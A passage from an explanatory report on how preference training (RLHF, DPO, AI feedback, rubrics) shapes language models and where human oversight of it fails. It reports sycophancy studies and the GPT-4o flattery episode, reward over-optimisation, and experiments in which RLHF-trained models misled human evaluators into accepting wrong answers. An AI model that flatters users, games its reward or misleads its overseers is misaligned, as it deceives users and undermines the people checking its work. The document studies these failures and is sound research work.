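In this formula $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term is the expected reward, meaning the average score $r(x,y)$ over prompts from the collection $D$ and the answers the model writes to them. The starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the starting one. For a single prompt it is

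$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where the sum covers every possible answer. It is zero if nothing has changed. The positive number $\beta$ determines how heavily the developer penalises change.

The penalty is useful because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those it has seen, and a model that moves far from those may earn high scores for bad answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time.

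With the penalty, the optimal trained model, $\pi^*$, has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It disappears when we divide A's probability by B's. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of A over B are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$$

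The trained model therefore gives reply A about 98 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of annotators preferred it. The next table, which sets B's score to zero, shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this.

| How often the model gives A | Expected reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (starting model) | 0.203 | 0.000 | 0.203 |
| 60% (annotators' split) | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.241 |
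| 98.3% (optimum) | 0.399 | 0.061 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.336 |

The model is not rewarded for staying at 60 per cent, because the penalty measures its distance from the starting model rather than from the annotators' opinions. Its expected reward rises the more often it gives A, and the penalty outweighs the gain only near 100 per cent.

The choice of 0.1 for $\beta$ is realistic, since Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that if a share $p$ of people prefers an answer, the optimal model gives it with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$, so typical values of $\beta$ raise the share to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that 80 per cent of people prefer appears 99.9999 per cent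 of the time.

Setting $\beta$ to 1 would restore the 60-40 split in the benefits example, but only because the starting model was neutral. If the starting model gave A 99 per cent of the time and six out of ten annotators preferred B, the trained model would still give A 98.5 per cent of the time with $\beta$ at 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports finding it in experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

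These formulas describe a perfectly trained model, and real training may fall well short of that. Still, Slocum and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in practice. When they asked a preference-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a close relative, it often reused the same name for the doctor and the same relationship.

As with a majority vote, whether this is a problem depends on why people disagreed. If the four annotators who preferred B misread the benefit rules, the training has removed most of their error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the Anthropic preference data they used, and that much of this may be random error. But if the four found reply A condescending, the training has almost eliminated the reply they wanted. The gap is 0.405 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the reward model which one applies.

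### Pooling preferences as an election

When there are more than two possible answers, even the majority's favourite may lose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices. They call the missing information "hidden context". It could be the annotator's income, her mood, or whether she was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

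Pooling annotators' comparisons of answers provably ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can fit any set of scores.

Suppose ten annotators rank three replies to a claimant in rent arrears. Six put the brief reply first, the detailed one second and a referral to an adviser last. The other four put the detailed reply first, the referral second and the brief reply last. With two points for first place and one for second, the detailed reply gets 14 points, the brief one 12 and the referral 4. The detailed reply wins, even though six of the ten annotators prefer the brief one to either alternative.

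This is arguably a sensible compromise, since nobody ranked the detailed reply last. But the six could overturn it by falsely ranking the detailed reply last. The detailed reply would then have 8 points, the referral 10 and the brief reply 12. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive to misreport their preferences. A contractor who doesn't know what her labels are for has little reason to do so, but a member of a representative panel with power over a public chatbot might.

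More seriously, a comparison doesn't show how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 richer students each lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant and 20 poorer students each gain 50. Mentioning the grant helps by 9.2 units per student on average, but the students would choose the answer that omits it by 80 votes to 20.

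Collecting more comparisons won't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from data showing only which answer each person preferred. A developer could also ask how strongly people feel, but the researchers acknowledge that a small group with extreme views might then dominate. They also show that pooling does rank answers by average benefit when the hidden context is random noise that affects every answer alike.

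### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can preserve disagreement by producing a range of scores for each answer. In the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, an answer that everyone finds acceptable gets a narrow range, and one that some people like and others hate gets a wide one. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They did not give the reward model the criterion behind each judgement.

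The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A model that recorded disagreement as a range of scores did so for 13.4 per cent when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks depended on judging answers by the bottom of their range. Without this cautious scoring, the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1 per cent of the jailbreaks, more than the ordinary model did.

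Slocum and colleagues instead change the reinforcement learning step. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied, and they control these two effects separately, using $\beta$ for closeness and $\alpha$ for variety. The optimal model then gives an answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. In the benefits example, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 would produce reply A about 88 per cent of the time, and an $\alpha$ of 1 would restore the 60-40 split. In their experiments, intermediate settings worked best, because the quality of the writing fell when they pushed variety too far.

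Proportional answers are not necessarily fair. If a chatbot mentions the Pell Grant in a random fifth of its conversations, four out of five poorer students still won't hear about it. To reach those students, the chatbot needs to find out who is asking, rather than change how often it gives each answer to everyone.

### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is complicated to run because the developer has to train a reward model and then have the language model write and rewrite answers while an algorithm adjusts it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of this. Their method, usually known as DPO, starts from the formula for the optimal model and rearranges it to give the reward:

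$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

It would be very expensive to calculate $Z(x)$, which involves every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels out. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for one comparison between a chosen answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$:

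$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l\mid x)}\right)$$

This expression no longer contains a reward model, so the developer trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The adjustment is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

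DPO still needs annotators, and in theory it also underrepresents the minority's preference. If six out of ten people prefer A, its loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the logarithm of the odds equals 0.405, which again gives A about 98 per cent of the time. DPO also works from a fixed set of comparisons, so people may never judge the answers the model learns to give later in training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that DPO's implied reward is unreliable for answers the starting model rarely gave.

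### Letting a model make the comparisons

Developers can also replace the annotators' judgements with AI feedback. A model compares the answers instead, and the rest of the training can go ahead as before. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this approach at Anthropic to train a chatbot to be harmless, guided by 16 written principles they called a constitution.

The researchers began with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When a prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the chatbot recommended an app. They then had the chatbot criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it, and the new answer advised against breaking in because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this process four times for each prompt, choosing principles at random, and fine-tuned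 a model on the rewritten answers.

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model received both answers with a randomly chosen principle and estimated the probability that each was better. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model. They then applied reinforcement learning as usual.

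The labels were probabilities, so they recorded some doubt, which a single annotator's choice does not. When the researchers had the judging model reason step by step first, it became almost certain of nearly every answer, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. They got better results by limiting the judging model's probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. This arbitrary limit restored some moderation but did not bring back any disagreement between people.

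Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the crowdworkers who tested the chatbots were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The earlier annotators had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which probably favoured evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Better instructions to the annotators might have closed part of the gap between human and AI feedback.

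Their argument from transparency is stronger. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of labels, which often remain private, and summarise what they teach a model. But a model still has to interpret "ethical" in each case, and Bai and colleagues warn that automating decisions in this way may make those decisions harder to see.

Each human decision had more influence in this arrangement. Each principle governed more than 11,000 comparisons on average, and the researchers say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. The chatbot learned harmlessness without human labels of harm, but it depended on human work at almost every other stage. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, made all the comparisons for helpfulness and judged the finished models.

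### Rewards from tests and rubrics

Some answers can be checked without asking people which they prefer. If a model writes a program to calculate housing benefit, the developer can run it on cases with known results and reward the model for getting them right. The same approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works for mathematics problems with known solutions. It prevents an appealing but wrong answer from winning a comparison, at least when the tests are good.

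People still have to decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that being able to check correctness doesn't settle whether to also reward style, consistency or shorter reasoning, or how much to reward them. For example, software for a benefits office could pass every test and still be too confusing for anyone there to maintain.

Developers have begun to use a model instead of an annotator to grade open-ended answers against a rubric. The grading model might check whether a reply about rent arrears states the deadline correctly, mentions emergency help and avoids blaming the claimant. The developer combines the results into one reward, so the quality of the training depends heavily on the grading model.

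### How much human comparison remains?

At least one major developer has greatly reduced its use of human annotation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training specialist models with automatic checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, the company says it has replaced the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with rubrics and a "generative reward model", a language model that evaluates answers by reasoning about them.

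DeepSeek's system uses the same network to write answers and judge them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both tasks. The company says this gives robust scores with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". But a model that misunderstands a benefit rule when writing an answer may misunderstand it again when judging that answer. Human annotators also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the model.

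The description gives no figure for "minimal", but even a few thousand human judgements can affect millions of later scores if a model learns how to judge from them. Who made those judgements then matters more, though there are fewer of them to examine.

We can't infer from one company's account how much the rest of the industry relies on human comparisons. Coyne, also writing in 2026, still describes RLHF as the dominant method for training models on preferences and says that DPO is becoming more popular. Both accounts could be right, because a developer might use human comparisons for a chatbot's manner and automatic tests for its code.

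Such details are often hard to establish from public documentation. Coyne found that technical reports often give only partial or implicit justification for choices about annotators, or none at all. A statement that a company "uses human feedback" could refer to 30,000 rankings or to a few hundred examples for an AI judge. To work out how much human judgement shaped a particular model, an outsider would need to know how many comparisons people made, which model's answers they judged, and how the developer weighted their choices against AI feedback and automatic tests.

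### What training changes before launch

However a developer obtains the rewards, the training changes how likely a model is to give each answer, which can be a powerful safeguard. If 99 out of 100 annotators reject a reply that insults a claimant, the same formula with $\beta$ at 0.1 favours the acceptable reply by odds of about $10^{20}$ to one. The chatbot would practically never give the insulting reply to that prompt, even when no employee is watching. Having people review every conversation would cost more.

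But the formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the starting model could give it. In the 60-40 example, the trained model still gives reply B about 1.7 per cent of the time. If B wrongly tells students not to apply, about 170 in every 10,000 conversations will contain bad advice. The reward model may also incorrectly score answers to prompts unlike those in its training data, or give high scores to answers that merely please people.

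A high score during training does not mean that anyone has approved what the model does later. InstructGPT still made things up after its training, and only a separate check on each output could have stopped those answers from reaching users.

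## Where does human feedback fail as a check on a model?

Suppose a claimant tells the benefits office's chatbot that student grants never count as income, and the chatbot wrongly agrees. An annotator who did not know the rule may have preferred a reply like this. Or the annotators may have judged every reply correctly, but the reward model learned the wrong pattern from their judgments, for example that good replies agree with the claimant. In both cases reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because it moves the chatbot towards replies that score highly by mistake.

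These failures need different remedies. Teaching annotators the benefit rules would correct their own errors, but it would not fix a reward model that learns the wrong pattern from correct judgements. A reward model that matched the annotators' judgements more closely would also reproduce their errors more closely.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the trained model. It also separates problems that better practice could address, such as careless labelling, from "fundamental" ones, which developers could fully overcome only by using something other than RLHF. The fundamental problems include people's poor judgment of difficult work and the fact that a model rewarded for approval can gain by misleading the people who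 approve.

Much of the evidence behind this map was indirect in 2023. Casper and colleagues wrote, for instance, that it was unclear how far RLHF caused sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Researchers have since measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. Developers such as DeepSeek have also replaced many human comparisons with automatic tests and AI judges. These tests and judges make mistakes too, and training can exploit them as it can exploit annotators' mistakes.

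### What annotators miss

Annotators sometimes lack the information they need to judge a model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked the same on screen. More careful annotators would also have mistaken one for the other. An annotator who sees the benefits chatbot's reply but not the benefit rules similarly lacks information needed to judge the reply.

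People can miss a model's errors even when they have the information needed to find them. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors.

The wording of an answer can also hide its errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate models' answers from 1 to 5 while another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors did. A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore penalize such refusals more than factual errors.

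The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect, but we can't tell from this whether confident wording raised the quality ratings or good answers sounded confident.

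If annotators reward confidence, RLHF should make models more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single model. Developers can also tell annotators to reward humility, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Asking annotators about each kind of error separately helps only partly. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although they were supposed to judge the facts regardless of the question. They seem to have let a low opinion of the whole answer affect their other judgements.

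Some annotators may be handing their work to chatbots. Casper and colleagues say this is increasingly common among knowledge workers and defeats the purpose of human oversight, citing a 2023 study by Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues. They don't estimate how many preference labels this affects. Annotators paid per item have an obvious incentive to use a chatbot, probably most of all when they have to write a whole demonstration rather than choose the better of two replies.

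An annotator secretly using a chatbot is worse than a developer openly using AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic chose the judging model and published its principles. When an annotator asks a chatbot, the dataset records the chatbot's choice as a human preference, and the developer doesn't know which model made it or what the model was asked. That model may also miss the same errors as the one in training. A developer can ban chatbots and record annotators' screens, but recording is intrusive and somebody has to watch the footage.

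### When the learned reward keeps rising

A reward model's mistakes are hard to study separately when the people supplying its data also make mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing the people with one of InstructGPT's reward models, which had 6 billion parameters, and treating its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model to score highly on a smaller reward model and tracked how its true score changed.

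In this experiment, the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell. Annotator error cannot explain this, because the labels were correct by definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the true reward well:

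$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ and the trained model $\pi$, and $R(d)$ is the average true reward, counted from zero at the start. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much training helps, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the slope is zero.

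If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the peak is at $d = e$, or about 2.72. The table assumes that the learned reward rises in a straight line, which is roughly what the researchers saw.

| Distance from the start ($d$) | KL divergence ($d^2$) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
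| 8 | 64 | 8.00 | −0.32 |

By the last row, the model is worse than when training began, yet its learned reward is the highest in the table. In the benefits office, annotators might have preferred replies that quoted the relevant rule. The chatbot would improve at first by quoting rules more often. Later it might quote six rules in every reply, five of them irrelevant, and its learned reward would still rise.

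The same thing happens with a simpler method called best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The formula for this method is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

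Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without it. The researchers compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings.

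Stopping early is a good remedy if the developer knows where the peak is. The learned reward doesn't show this, so the developer needs fresh human judgements of the model's latest answers. But if those annotators have the same weaknesses as the ones who supplied the training data, they may also like the answers that the reward model overrated. Casper and colleagues note more generally that because human approval is used both to train and to test reward models, failures in training and testing tend to coincide.

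### Sycophancy and what people prefer

Sycophancy may be the clearest example of training exploiting a human weakness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when users said they liked it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes changed the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

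To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's annotators, taken from its helpfulness data. GPT-4 described each pair of replies using 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful replies, so their choices rewarded both truth and agreement, which gives a model little guidance when the user is wrong.

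Sharma and colleagues tested that situation with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

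This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. But it was also lenient in one way, because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconception themselves. A real user who does has more reason to enjoy being told she is right.

Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to slant its feedback towards the user's wishes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, those answers repeated users' mistakes less often and deferred less to their beliefs. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning started, so human comparisons can't be its only cause.

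More recent measurements support that more complicated account. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 saved versions of openly available models from five families, at stages from the base model to release. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

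This points to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the effect can't be attributed to preference training alone. Yao and colleagues conclude that giving in to objections is one of two sycophantic behaviours with different origins.

A developer may need more than one remedy for sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the models' replies identified the kind with 57.8 per cent accuracy, while the models' internal activity separated the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. An annotator also sees only the reply, so would probably struggle to tell them apart. There is also little research on whether people find these replies sycophantic.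 *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no evaluation of how people perceive it.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simple remedy: inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation the reward model judged. This made its choices less sycophantic, but it remained far from a perfect judge. They also had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. The ordinary Claude 2 reward model, without the added request, picked a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would have done so about 25 per cent of the time, so in many cases the reward model picked a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

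### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company said this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

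The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

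A thumbs-up comes from the person the model is flattering, usually moments after the flattery, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers judged other people's misconceptions. Someone who asks whether to leave her job may like an enthusiastic yes and regret it a month later, when she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model seemed "slightly off", Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. The testers' impression was accurate, but they had no power to delay the launch. The evidence that outweighed their concern came from users, whose approval the update had trained the model to win.

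In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised remedies that included changes to the model's training and standing instructions. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. That is true, but letting users choose a personality wouldn't necessarily help. If some chose flattery, the company would still have to decide whether to provide it.

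### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch, without instructing the models to mislead anyone. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

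The researchers used two versions of the reward for the reading task, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot comparison site. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests, and it matched people's judgements almost as well as people's judgements matched each other.

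| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models' work more often after RLHF, though the models had barely improved at either task. In the setting in the table's first row, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between two answers.

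Laziness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used all the available time on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it. When the researchers trained models for correctness instead of the imperfect reward, the models did improve, and their remaining errors misled people far less. This suggests that errors in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were the main problem.

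The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. The rates might be quite different for specialists who can spend an afternoon on an answer. But many of the comparisons developers collect come from people who spend even less time than these evaluators did. Wen and colleagues also point out that a developer who spot-checks a few outputs can be misled in the same way as an evaluator.

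The researchers also tried to use the models' internal activity to detect wrong answers. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment.

### Can another model help the annotator?

One response is to give annotators an assistant that looks for errors. It might flag that a chatbot's reply about student grants leaves out an exception to the rule. The annotator then has to check that claim against the rule, which is much easier than searching the whole reply for errors. She can ignore the critique if it turns out to be mistaken.

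After seeing how many errors people missed in summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Nat McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model could help people find bugs in code, although it sometimes described bugs that did not exist. Wen and colleagues say that Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but that most work on helping evaluators does not include such tests.

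Other kinds of help have had less success. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people judged a model's answers on subjects they knew little about: medicine, two areas of law, and the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75 per cent of the two-choice questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with the model and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, which was still lower than if they had accepted all of the model's original answers. Each person saw one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. With an overall accuracy of 71 per cent, participants must therefore have ended up with the wrong answer in roughly 100 cases where the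 model had originally been right.

The 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants found contradictions in the model's statements or pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning. Participants would find fewer contradictions with a more consistent model.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They did better than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, which is the case a safeguard is meant to catch, but not significantly better overall. The researchers had not planned the comparison that showed this benefit, so it should be repeated before developers rely on it.

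The second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the model's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could look up to check its claims. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The guidance may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to help.

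After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms three accurate details in an answer may trust its conclusion more, even though the error is in a fourth. The questions the model got wrong may also have been ones on which online sources tend to mislead people, which would produce the same pattern without confirmation bias. Another ten people who never saw the model's answers were right 73 per cent of the time, and two of them outperformed all 106 participants in the main study. That group is too small to be conclusive, but its results give developers a reason to collect some judgements before showing annotators a model's answers.

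These results are less encouraging than earlier ones, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and suggest that, on factual questions, people may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. This strategy works only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

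Debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge, has also helped people in several experiments. But those experiments often compared it with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting the adviser was a bad strategy. Trusting a model that is usually right is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method had outperformed people who simply consulted a leading model that argued for its own answer. A developer who wants to use critiques should therefore count both the wrong answers that critiques help annotators reject and the right answers that critiques lead them to abandon.

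## Under what conditions do annotators work?

An annotator who suspects that a chatbot's answer is wrong needs time to check it. If she thinks her instructions are wrong, she needs to be able to tell someone without risking her job. The developer whose model she helps train usually buys her work through an intermediary, either an outsourcing firm or an online platform, rather than employing her directly. The intermediary sets her pay and the time she has for each task, but the price the developer pays and the deadlines it sets limit both.

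### From developer to annotator

Developers disclose little about these arrangements. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published in March 2026 by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva relied on public sources such as press reports, union statements and company publications, so the real number is probably higher. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the work takes place in poorer countries.

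Outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital employ or contract people to deliver a service to a client. Their annotators may work shifts in an office for a monthly wage. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker offer tasks to a large pool of people who work remotely as independent contractors. They earn money per task, and only if the client accepts the result. Specialist contractors, such as scientists hired for their knowledge, may find work through either kind of company. The categories overlap. For example, Silva counts Appen as an outsourcing firm, while other researchers rate it as a platform.

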